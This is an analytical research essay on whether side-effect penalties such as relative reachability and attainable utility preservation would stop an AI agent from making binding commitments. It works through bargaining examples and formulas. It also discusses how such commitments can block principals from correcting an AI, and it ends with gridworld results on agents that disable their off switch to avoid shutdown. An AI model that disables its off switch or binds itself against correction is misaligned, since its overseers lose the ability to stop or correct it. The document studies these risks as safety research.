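# Would side-effect penalties stop an AI from making binding commitments? Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation applied to self-binding

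## Binding commitments and penalties for side effects

A binding commitment is an act by which an agent removes some of its own later options, or makes them less attractive, so that others can rely on what it will do. A firm makes one when it signs a contract with a heavy cancellation fee, and a general makes one when he burns the bridge behind his army. In AI safety research, a side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world beyond its task. Two of the best-known penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, both measure this change in terms of options. Relative reachability adds up how much harder it has become to reach states of the world. Attainable utility preservation adds up how much the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals has changed.

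A commitment works by removing options, which these penalties discourage. An AI agent that bargains or buys for someone may therefore incur a penalty for making a commitment its employer wants. But an AI that binds itself may also limit what the people who are supposed to correct it can do, and then the penalty looks more like a safeguard.

### Why giving up options can pay

An extra option does no harm to someone choosing alone, who can always decline it, but it can do harm when another person is also choosing and can see which options are open. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his work on bargaining on this point. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he put it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

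A small game from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) shows the effect in numbers. Column first picks left or right, and Row sees that choice before picking top or bottom.

| | Column picks left | Column picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks top | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 1, Column 0 |
| Row picks bottom | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 2 |

Suppose first that Row has made no commitment. If Column goes left, Row answers with top, which gives Row 2 instead of 0 and gives Column 5. If Column goes right, Row answers with bottom, which gives Row 5 instead of 1 and gives Column 2. Column can predict both responses, so Column goes left and Row gets 2.

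Now suppose that, before Column moves, Row arranges to lose 5 points whenever it plays top. Row's payoffs in the top line fall to −3 and −4, so Row will play bottom whatever Column does. Column now gets 1 from playing left and 2 from playing right, so it plays right. Row gets 5 instead of 2, although it only made some outcomes worse for itself, and it never incurs the 5-point loss.

In Schelling's account, a player commits by cutting some of its own payoffs, and the cut must be both visible and irreversible. If Column never hears of the fine, Column goes left as before, and Row can then do no better than play bottom and collect 0, so a hidden commitment leaves Row worse off than no commitment. Timing also matters. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, each bound by their own offer from the moment they sign it. If their letters cross, both are bound to incompatible demands and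 no sale takes place.

In this game, Row gains exactly what Column loses, but other commitments help both sides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that is credibly committed to erasing any private information it receives, which people cannot reliably do with their own memories. The same ability makes threats more effective. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the files after payment. Leskelä likewise concludes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that credible commitments can stabilize good agreements but also make extortion more effective. Whether an AI's ability to bind itself is good or bad therefore depends on what it commits to.

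### Impossible or merely costly

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that one either cannot go back on it or would be significantly worse off for doing so. These two kinds of commitment are quite different, and Schelling's example of a house sale includes both.

A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows how much the buyer values it, so she has no reason to believe he will stop at $16,000. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. The buyer can still pay $17,000, but he would lose money by doing so. The bet works only if the forfeit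 is large enough. If it were only $1,000, he would still gain from any price below $19,000, and a well-informed seller would hold out for close to that.

The buyer could instead be an agent whose board of directors has authorized at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. This agent cannot pay $17,000, whatever personal penalty he is willing to accept.

Schelling pointed out a weakness in the costly version. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and the third party has reason to accept because the bet pays nothing if the seller gives in at $16,000. The commitment therefore holds only as long as the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal. One remedy is to make the same bet with many people, since negotiating with all of them may be impractical.

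Commitments also differ in who has to take part. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates unilateral devices, which one agent can set up alone, from multilateral ones such as legal contracts, which need everyone's consent. Either kind can be unconditional or can depend on what others do. Unilateral, unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because they require only that an agent can shape its own incentives or options. An AI system might also commit by letting a counterparty read its code and see what it will do. Leskelä doubts that this will work soon, because current machine-learning systems are so opaque. If she is right, AI agents will mostly have to bind themselves the way people do, by making deposits, signing contracts, appointing delegates or giving up options irreversibly. These all change the outside world in ways that a side-effect penalty could register.

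### An AI that answers to principals

Schelling's house buyer can bind himself because nobody has authority over him. An AI system normally acts for a principal, a person or organization entitled to correct it. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its principals. It does not mean eagerness to be switched off. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) ask for an agent that has a reason to accept shutdown and no reason to shut itself down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves corrigibility for one agent design across a broad range of model universes that meet a stated condition.

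If the house buyer is an AI whose principals can lift the $16,000 limit with a single message, the seller only has to wait for that message. An AI cannot bind itself if its principals can always override it without losing anything. If nobody can lift the limit, the seller will take it seriously, but the limit will also hold if the principals later find that they badly need the house and would gladly pay $17,000. A binding commitment may therefore prevent the principals from correcting the AI on the matter it covers.

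*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI systems. In an extreme case, the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. The system made retaliation credible because, once triggered, it left little chance to call off the launch. Even when people keep an override, they may not use it. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board; its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it.

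Costly commitments make the dilemma less severe. If the AI has posted a forfeit, its principals can still step in and pay it, and the counterparty relies on the size of the forfeit rather than on anyone being unable to back out. How much this helps, and whether a corrigible AI can sign agreements at all, is still disputed.

### What a side-effect penalty is for

Side-effect penalties were developed for a different problem. Designers tell a learning agent what to do through a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does in each situation, but they rarely manage to list everything the agent should leave alone. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain the aim of the penalties with two examples. In the first, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path.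 In the second, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

Suppose that, by default, one agent would break a vase in its path and another would break eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but designers want to prevent only the first. The first agent can avoid the vase by walking slightly further, while the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on all irreversible acts would therefore rule out the omelette, however valuable it was. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna accordingly defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective.

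Turner and colleagues add a reason that bears directly on corrigibility. They treat writing a reward function as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, the agent optimizes it, and the designers notice mistakes and supply a better one. If a factory robot has meanwhile wrecked expensive equipment, the corrected reward comes too late. An agent that keeps many options open will probably keep the ones needed to optimize the corrected reward, even though nobody yet knows which those are.

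The formal setting has few parts. At each time step the world is in some *state*. The agent chooses an *action*, the world passes to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. One special action, the *no-op*, does nothing: it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The penalty then enters as a subtraction:

total reward = task reward − β × (deviation of the new state from a baseline state)

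The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each carry a weighted penalty of 10 points, that the shortcut that breaks the vase gains 1 point by saving time, and that the omelette is worth 50. The agent walks round the vase and makes the omelette, though nobody has told it that vases matter more than eggs. It treats them differently only because the omelette adds more task reward than the shortcut does, so it would also make a binding commitment if the payoff were large enough.

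Much then depends on β, the weight on the penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret their version of it as how much the designer doubts that the task reward is right. In their tests, the agent never reached the goal when the weight was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each test world and kept the best, which designers of a deployed agent could not do.

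### Three baselines and two faults

A deviation is measured against a *baseline*, and the choice of baseline turned out to cause problems of its own.

The starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, is the obvious baseline, but a penalty measured from it also counts changes the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal square equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the customer has eaten, every state with an intact dish is out of reach, and the agent is penalized for this. Agents using this baseline with either relative reachability or the attainable-utility measure took the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left it alone, so here the penalty made behaviour worse. This fault is called *interference*. It would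 presumably extend to other people's commitments. A colleague who signs a ten-year lease also puts some states out of reach, so an agent with this baseline would have a reason to prevent the signature.

The *inaction* baseline removes this fault by comparing the actual state with the state the world would be in had the agent never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for it. A second test, with a vase on the belt, exposed a new problem. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Since the vase would have broken had the agent never acted, the actual world differs from the baseline at every step after the rescue, and the agent keeps being penalized for the difference. Agents with the standard, discounted form of relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt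 to break, a fault called *offsetting*. A version that counts only lost reachability, and ignores how many steps a change takes, avoids this fault because it doesn't penalize a reversible act like lifting a vase, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

A problem similar to offsetting arises in bargaining. Suppose an agent has made a promise and already benefited from the other side's trust, but is still penalized at each step for having promised. It then has a continuing incentive to undo the promise if it can, which is the risk that counterparties want commitments to protect them from.

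Turner and colleagues proposed the third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which compares the actual state with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward. From then on, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would be a new deviation. With every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested on this baseline, the agent kept the vase safe and did not interfere with the sushi.

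On its own, the stepwise inaction baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent sets a vase down on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too, so the agent isn't penalized. An *inaction rollout* fixes this by projecting what follows if the agent does nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, so that the later breakage shows up in the comparison.

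Krakovna has since turned against the stepwise baseline. Her example on AXRP is an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, that becomes the baseline, so closing it to keep out wind and burglars counts as a new deviation, even though this kind of offsetting is desirable. She now leans towards the plain inaction baseline, with a better task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. For example, an agent rewarded for every moment the vase is whole will not put the vase back.

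In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) doubt that rewarding an agent for keeping its task done would solve the problem of offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Rewards large enough to prevent this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage, many tasks have no clear finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They call offsetting an unsolved problem. They also note that doing nothing is not always safe, since a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Similarly, an agent halfway through a contract may well breach it by doing nothing.

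### From low impact to attainable utility

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, asked how to keep a very powerful AI with a crude goal, such as making paperclips, from remaking the world. They subtracted a scaled penalty for impact from the AI's goal, and capped the value of the goal but not the penalty, so that no amount of success could offset unlimited disruption. They measured impact against a world in which nobody had successfully turned the AI on. One proposed measure tracked millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and penalized the AI if switching it on shifted their probabilities. Krakovna credits them with introducing the comparison with inaction. Their treatment was abstract and gave no measure that one could run on a test agent.

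Krakovna and colleagues proposed a side-effect penalty called relative reachability in 2018. Earlier methods penalized an agent only for losing the ability to return to its starting state, so breaking one vase counted as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability takes into account how reachable all states are, so the penalty grows with the damage. In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, relative reachability led it to take a longer path and leave the box where it could still be moved. The simpler penalty didn't stop the agent from pushing the box into a corner, where it was stuck permanently.

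Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It replaces the list of states with a list of other goals, and counts gains in the ability to achieve them as well as losses. The goals did not need to resemble anything the designers cared about, and five randomly generated ones were enough to produce cautious behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the approach to the supervision of AI systems, replacing the original value estimates with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes within a guaranteed bound.

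Does a binding commitment count as a side effect under relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, and should it? The test worlds of 2018 and 2019 contain boxes, vases, sushi, pacing humans and off switches, but no counterparty who behaves differently because the agent has bound itself, so how the two measures treat a commitment has to be worked out from their definitions. Under Krakovna's informal definition, the answer would depend on whether the commitment was needed. A signature without which the other side will not deal at all is like breaking the eggs, and a sweeping promise made to close the talks a day sooner is closer to breaking the vase. But the formulas contain no test of need. They measure changes in what can be reached or achieved, and β and the task reward determine which changes are worth making. The formulas also don't distinguish options the principals wanted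 removed from options they were relying on to correct the agent later.

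## A supply contract and an exclusivity pledge scored by both measures

A few short formulas determine whether either measure penalizes a commitment, and by how much. This section applies them to two business deals, a contract to sell a machine to one buyer and a pledge never to supply a buyer's rival. Both examples are new, and their scores are calculations from the published definitions rather than experimental results.

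### The formulas

Relative reachability starts from the *reachability* of a state y from a state x, which Krakovna and colleagues define as

R(x; y) = the highest value, over all policies π, of E[γᵣ^N]

A policy π is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γᵣ is greater than 0 and at most 1. If γᵣ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γᵣ is 1, the number of steps has no effect, and R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y that the agent can achieve. In a world without chance, this *undiscounted* reachability is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't.

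The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. The "max" replaces any negative difference with 0, so a state that has become easier to reach does not reduce the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues consider an example with two vases and four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Once the agent breaks the first vase, it can never again reach the state with both whole or the state with only the second broken, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. With discounting, the penalty is (1 + γᵣ)/4, because one of the lost states was originally a step away. The state with both vases broken is now closer than before, but this does not reduce the penalty.

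For attainable utility preservation (AUP), designers write the other goals as auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i, discounted over time, that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. Writing ∅ for the no-op, Turner and colleagues define

PENALTY(s, a) = the sum, over all i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = the sum, over all i, of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

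R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward, and λ is the weight of the penalty, like β in relative reachability. The vertical bars take absolute values, so gains count as well as losses. Dividing by SCALE is necessary because the units of a reward are arbitrary, and doubling all the auxiliary rewards would otherwise double the penalty. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simpler version that divides by the number of auxiliary rewards instead, and this difference matters for contracts.

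Krakovna and colleagues fit both measures into one general form, which they call a value-difference measure:

d_VD(s; s′) = the sum, over all x, of w_x × f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

Each x is a source of value, V_x(s) is how much of it the agent can attain from state s, and w_x is its weight. For relative reachability, each x is a state to reach, every weight is 1/|S|, and f keeps only losses. For attainable utility preservation (AUP), each x is an auxiliary reward, every weight is 1 divided by the number of rewards, and f is the absolute value. Designers can swap the two versions of f, which gives an absolute form of relative reachability and a decrease-only form of AUP. In all four versions, V_x measures what the agent itself could attain. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, not those of the people it affects.

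### Selling a machine by contract

Suppose an AI agent has one machine to sell and four possible buyers. The world has seven states: the agent is uncommitted, it has a contract with buyer 1, it has sold the machine to buyer 1, 2, 3 or 4, or it has decided for good to keep the machine. Sales are final, and the agent cannot get out of the contract, even by paying a forfeit. Nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the stepwise inaction baseline is the state before the agent's last action, and inaction rollouts make no difference.

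From the uncommitted state, the agent can reach all seven states. After signing, it can reach only two, the contracted state and the sale to buyer 1. After delivering, it can reach only its current state.

| Action | States within reach before | States within reach after | Undiscounted RR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign with buyer 1 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 |
| Deliver to buyer 1 under the contract | 2 | 1 | 1/7 |
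| Sell to buyer 1 without a contract | 7 | 1 | 6/7 |

Signing and delivering incur a total penalty of 6/7, the same as a sale without a prior commitment. The totals match because, in a world without chance where nothing happens unless the agent acts, every action either leaves the set of reachable states unchanged or shrinks it. The penalties along any route therefore add up to the number of reachable states lost between start and finish, divided by |S|. Committing to something the agent would have done anyway brings the penalty forward without increasing the total.

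An agent that discounts future rewards has a small reason to wait, because it discounts later penalties more. Turner and colleagues used a default discount factor of 0.996 per step. At that rate, the total penalty is 0.85 for signing ten steps before delivery and 0.82 for waiting to sell at the end.

The plain inaction baseline, which Krakovna now prefers, penalizes signing much more heavily, because the agent incurs a penalty of 5/7 at each step while the contract is outstanding. Signing ten steps before delivery therefore adds 50/7, or about 7.1, to the total penalty for the same sale. An agent with this baseline would delay signing as long as it could, but a buyer who needs to plan ahead wants the contract signed early.

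AUP can also penalize the contract more than the uncommitted sale, this time because of SCALE. Suppose there are seven auxiliary rewards, each of which gives 1 per step in only one of the seven states, and the agent is patient enough that a few steps' delay hardly matters. The penalty for signing is 5/7, as before. But only two of the rewards are still attainable in the contracted state, so SCALE, which divides the penalty, has fallen from 7 to 2, and the penalty for delivery is 1/2 instead of 1/7. The total penalty is now 1.21 for the contract and 0.86 for the uncommitted sale. The agent is penalized more for giving up an option when it has few left. If designers divide by the number of auxiliary rewards instead, as in the 2022 version, the two totals are equal again.

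So with a stepwise baseline and a fixed denominator, neither measure penalizes a contract simply for being a contract. Penalties arise when a commitment rules out things the agent could otherwise have kept doing, or not doing, indefinitely.

### Pledging never to supply a rival

Now suppose that the agent supplies parts. A buyer would lease extra machinery and order more if it could be sure that the agent would never supply its main rival, and the agent can make a pledge to that effect that nobody can undo. There are five states:

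- no deal
- ordinary supply to the buyer
- supply to the rival
- pledged, with no supply yet
- pledged supply, after the buyer has invested

The agent can move freely among the first three states because ordinary deals can end. It can also move between the last two because the buyer can return the leased machinery if supply stops. It can make the pledge at any time, but it can never go back from the last two states to the first three.

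An ordinary deal has an undiscounted penalty of 0 because all five states stay reachable. The pledge makes three of the five unreachable, so its penalty is 3/5. Starting supply afterwards adds no penalty.

If ordinary supply earns a total task reward of 10 points and pledged supply earns 16 because of the larger orders, the agent compares 10 with 16 − (3/5)β. These are equal at β = 10. When β is higher, the agent refuses the pledge and takes the ordinary deal.

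This holds even if the agent would never have supplied the rival. Suppose supplying the rival is worth only 2 points, so the agent would always prefer the buyer. The agent then loses no points by making the pledge, but the penalty is still 3/5, because reachability depends on how well the best policy for reaching a state would do, whether or not the agent would follow it. The buyer may have good reason to want the pledge, since it cannot be sure what the agent prefers or that those preferences will stay the same.

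Only one of the three lost states involves the rival. The other two are "no deal" and "ordinary supply", which count as lost only because the agent can't return to an unpledged state. Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant for large worlds that gives credit for reaching a state similar to the target. If designers treat "no deal" as equivalent to "pledged, with no supply yet", and ordinary supply as equivalent to pledged supply, the pledge removes only one of the five states, and the agent accepts it for any β below 30. Describing the same business decision in finer detail can instead raise the penalty. If the designers split "supply to the rival" into ten states, one for each of ten products, the pledge removes 12 of 14 states and the agent refuses it once β exceeds 7.

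The baseline again makes a large difference. A promise meant to last forever is about the worst case for plain inaction, because the agent incurs a penalty of 3/5 at every step after the pledge. Over 20 steps, the length of an episode in several of the published tests, the penalty totals 12, and the agent refuses the pledge at any β above 0.5.

### The same pledge under attainable utility preservation

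To score the pledge with AUP, designers have to choose auxiliary rewards. The closest match to relative reachability is to use one reward per state, each giving 1 per step in its state and 0 elsewhere. A patient agent can attain all five rewards before it pledges and two afterwards, so PENALTY is 3, SCALE is 5, and the scaled penalty is again 3/5. The agent refuses to pledge if λ exceeds 10.

Turner and colleagues mostly used random auxiliary rewards, which give each state a random number between 0 and 1. A patient agent can then attain the highest number among the states it can reach. On average, the highest of five such numbers is 5/6 and the highest of two is 2/3. With many random rewards, the pledge therefore has a penalty of (5/6 − 2/3) ÷ (5/6), or 1/5, and the agent accepts it for any λ below 30. The penalty is smaller because losing a state matters less when another state serves a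 goal nearly as well.

In both calculations every change is a loss. The buyer's investment adds nothing, because an agent that does nothing now could still make the pledge later. But business offers often lapse. Suppose the buyer will place its larger orders elsewhere unless the agent pledges at once. If the agent waits, it can still reach the first three states but can never reach the last two.

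The table shows the penalties under three auxiliary rewards, each used alone. Ordinary supply and supply to the rival are both 10 units per step, pledged supply is 16, and the warehouse can hold 10 units when nothing is being shipped. Taking the ordinary deal has no penalty in any row.

| Auxiliary reward | Best attainable after waiting | Best attainable after pledging | Decrease-only penalty | Absolute penalty | Under the absolute penalty, agent refuses if λ exceeds |
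|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units shipped to anyone | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Units shipped to the rival | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Units kept in stock | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | never refuses |

In the first row, the agent receives a penalty of 0.6 only because the buyer's investment lets it ship more. The commitment has worked as intended, but the absolute penalty counts this success as a side effect. Turner and colleagues chose absolute changes so that an agent would be penalized for the attainable utility it gains by avoiding shutdown. A counterparty's investment is a desirable change, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all differences can interfere with such changes more than penalizing decreases does.

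The second and third rows show how much the penalty depends on the auxiliary rewards. A reward for supplying the rival gives the pledge the largest penalty a loss can produce, while a reward for keeping stock gives it none. Turner and colleagues suggest that, in complicated settings, a few rewards loosely related to the task may be enough. For a supplier, those would probably include some measure of sales, and the agent would then be penalized for making a good deal.

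Discounting has a subtler effect in the version where the offer stays open, with one auxiliary reward per state and the penalty measured as the average change. This example assumes that each move takes one step and that the agent can pledge from any of the first three states. The scores for the pledge include the move from pledging to supplying.

| Discount factor | Decrease-only: ordinary deal | Decrease-only: pledge | Refuses above | Absolute: ordinary deal | Absolute: pledge | Refuses above |
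|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 10.7 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 10.9 |

Heavier discounting lowers the decrease-only penalty for the pledge, because losing options a step away counts for less. The absolute penalty offsets most of this reduction, because it also penalizes the pledge for bringing the buyer's investment a step closer. Ordinary deals start to incur a penalty too. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect in their tests, where a low discount factor produced a substantial penalty for merely moving around.

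All these scores assume the agent knows the buyer will invest, but in a real negotiation the buyer's plans are hidden. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that the need to observe states limits both measures to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds. An agent that had to guess the buyer's response would have to estimate each attainable value, and any errors in those estimates would carry over into its penalty.

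### Why a smaller set never scores better

In relative reachability, the function f turns every gain into 0, so the penalty can never fall below 0. Doing nothing already has a penalty of 0, and giving up an option can't improve on that, however much it improves what other people do. The benefit of a commitment can raise the agent's score only through the task reward, as the 6 extra points did in the pledge. If the designers left that benefit out of the task reward, the agent's score would reflect only the penalty.

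Economists have studied the same issue as a choice between menus, where a person picks a set of options today and one item from it tomorrow. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered people for whom a set is always at least as good as any of its subsets, and showed that their preferences can be explained as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a menu is then the sum, over possible tastes, of the value of its best item according to each taste. Removing an item can lower some of the terms in this sum but never raise one.

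Kreps's sum closely resembles a sum of attainable utilities, with auxiliary rewards in place of tastes. Turner and colleagues want an agent to keep its options open because its designers may later correct its goal, much as Kreps's diner wants a long menu because she doesn't know what she will feel like eating. If uncertainty about the goal were the only consideration, it would be right to build in a preference for flexibility.

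*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes people who sometimes strictly prefer a smaller menu. In their terms, a person has a preference for commitment at a set A if she prefers some subset of A to A itself. In their example, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants to eat a vegetarian dish but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She ranks a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish first, one that serves both second, and one that serves only hamburgers last.

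Their formula for the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

The function u measures how good an item is when there is no temptation, and v measures how tempting it is. For illustration, let u be 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 and 3 respectively. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. If the menu has both, she chooses the vegetarian dish, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3. But resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7, so she is better off with only the vegetarian dish on the menu, even though she eats the same dish either way.

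The pledge has this structure even though the rival's orders don't tempt the AI supplier. The agent would never use the option to supply the rival, but it loses 6 points by having it, because the buyer won't invest while the option exists. For Gul and Pesendorfer, the harm arises within the person who chooses, while for Schelling it comes from how somebody else responds. A measure based on the best attainable outcome for each goal, with the other side's response held fixed, can't capture either kind of harm.

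Choice theory can model both motives at once. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's analysis to people who want flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others. How to model the wish for commitment is less settled. Gul and Pesendorfer assume Set Betweenness: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini object in *Temptation Driven Preferences* that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation, and they propose two other axioms instead. Gul and Pesendorfer had themselves named some exceptions, such as when several temptations together are harder to resist than the strongest one alone.

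The weights w_x in the value-difference form could express such a distinction. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others. If the weight on "supply to the rival" were 0 instead of 1/5, the undiscounted pledge would score 2/5, and the agent would accept it for any β below 15. A negative weight of −1/5, which goes beyond what they propose, would count the loss of that state in the pledge's favour, lowering the score to 1/5 and raising the limit on β to 30. But someone has to know in advance which options the principals would be glad to lose, and this changes from one negotiation to the next. Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to specify which side effects are good or bad, since any attempt can go wrong in the same ways as the original reward.

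### Can the weight solve it?

Defenders can reply that these penalties were intended to discourage side effects, not ban them. A large enough reward outweighs the penalty for making a binding commitment, just as it outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs to make an omelette.

The reply works in the pledge example, since the agent signs if β is below 10. But the same β applies to everything else the agent does. Suppose the agent could also take a shortcut that permanently damages the warehouse, gains 1 point and carries a penalty of 1/5. β must be above 5 to prevent this, so any weight between 5 and 10 gives the right result in both cases. If the shortcut gained 3 points, β would have to be above 15, and no weight would both allow the pledge and prevent the damage.

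More generally, one penalty weight can separate wanted commitments from unwanted side effects only if every wanted commitment gains more reward per unit of penalty than every unwanted side effect. The vase and the omelette satisfy this condition easily, because an agent loses very little reward by walking round a vase. Bargaining may not satisfy it, because a pledge may improve a deal by only a few per cent while ruling out many other options, and a damaging shortcut may be very profitable.

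Even when a suitable weight exists, designers may not find it. Lindner and colleagues say that designers commonly start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, and they warn that lowering it in fixed steps can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights, including 30, 10 and 3. With those weights, the agent in the pledge example refuses to sign at 30, is indifferent at 10, and at 3 signs but also takes the 1-point shortcut, which damages the warehouse.

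In another example from Lindner and colleagues, no penalty weight λ is satisfactory. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the total mass of waste it releases, so it favours a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. If λ is high, the plant stands idle, and if it is lower, the plant may release poison. Changing λ doesn't make the penalty distinguish toxic waste from harmless waste. Similarly, β scales the penalty for lost options without exempting those the agent's principals wanted removed.

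The weights used in published tests give a rough sense of whether an agent would sign the pledge. Turner and colleagues used a task reward of 1 and a default λ of 0.67. They also showed that multiplying the task reward and λ by the same number leaves the agent's best policy unchanged, so the pledge can be rescaled to make the pledged supply worth 1 instead of 16. With one auxiliary reward per state, the limit on λ then falls from 10 to 0.625, and the agent refuses at the default setting. With random auxiliary rewards, the limit falls from 30 to 1.875, and the agent signs. For the same task and the same λ, the choice of auxiliary rewards could therefore determine whether the agent signs, even if its designers might have made that choice for other reasons.

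Turner and colleagues (2022) offer a principled way to set the weight. In their model, the designers know the true goal and have probability p of revealing it at each step. Until they do, the agent does best by trading off the reward it expects under its current information against its ability to pursue the goals it might be given, with a weight of p/(1 − p) on that ability. The weight is 1 if the designers have an even chance of revealing the goal at each step, and 1/9 if the chance is one in ten. On this view, an agent whose task is unlikely to change soon should make long commitments more readily than one whose principals are still working out what they want, which seems sensible.

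The same derivation does not justify penalizing gains. Its formula keeps the sign of the difference in attainable value, so gains offset losses. An agent that pledged before the offer lapsed, and could then ship 16 units instead of 10, would be credited for the extra 6. But the model also assumes that the designers can always deliver their correction, whatever the agent has done, and the absolute penalty exists because an agent might try to prevent that correction.

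*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* criticizes the original AUP for offering no principled way to choose the penalty weight λ for a given safety target. Its own method raises λ after each observed harm and lowers it after safe steps. A supplier whose λ is adjusted this way might refuse the pledge soon after an unrelated harm, then sign it on the same terms a month later.

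## An agent that disables its off switch

The published experiments closest to a binding commitment involve an off switch. An agent that disables its off switch irreversibly takes away its principals' power to stop it, much as a contract that nobody can cancel would. Unlike the exclusivity pledge, which removed some of the agent's options, disabling the switch leaves the agent with more options than doing nothing, because doing nothing ends in shutdown.

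### Which penalties protected the switch

Turner and colleagues designed the test, and Krakovna and colleagues ran their own version. Both versions take place in a gridworld, a small simulated room made of squares. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, but a shutdown will end the episode before it gets there unless it first disables its off switch. The designers want it to leave the switch alone, even though it then earns nothing.

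Krakovna and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of how much future reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the entries by trial and error. The agent's choices became gradually less random over 9,000 episodes and were not random in the last 1,000. The agent never saw its performance score, which was 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for disabling the switch. The published results average this score over 20 random seeds at the best of the eight penalty weights, so a penalty that failed did so even at its most favourable weight.

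| Penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, decrease-only | leaves the switch alone | disables it |
| Relative reachability, absolute | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |
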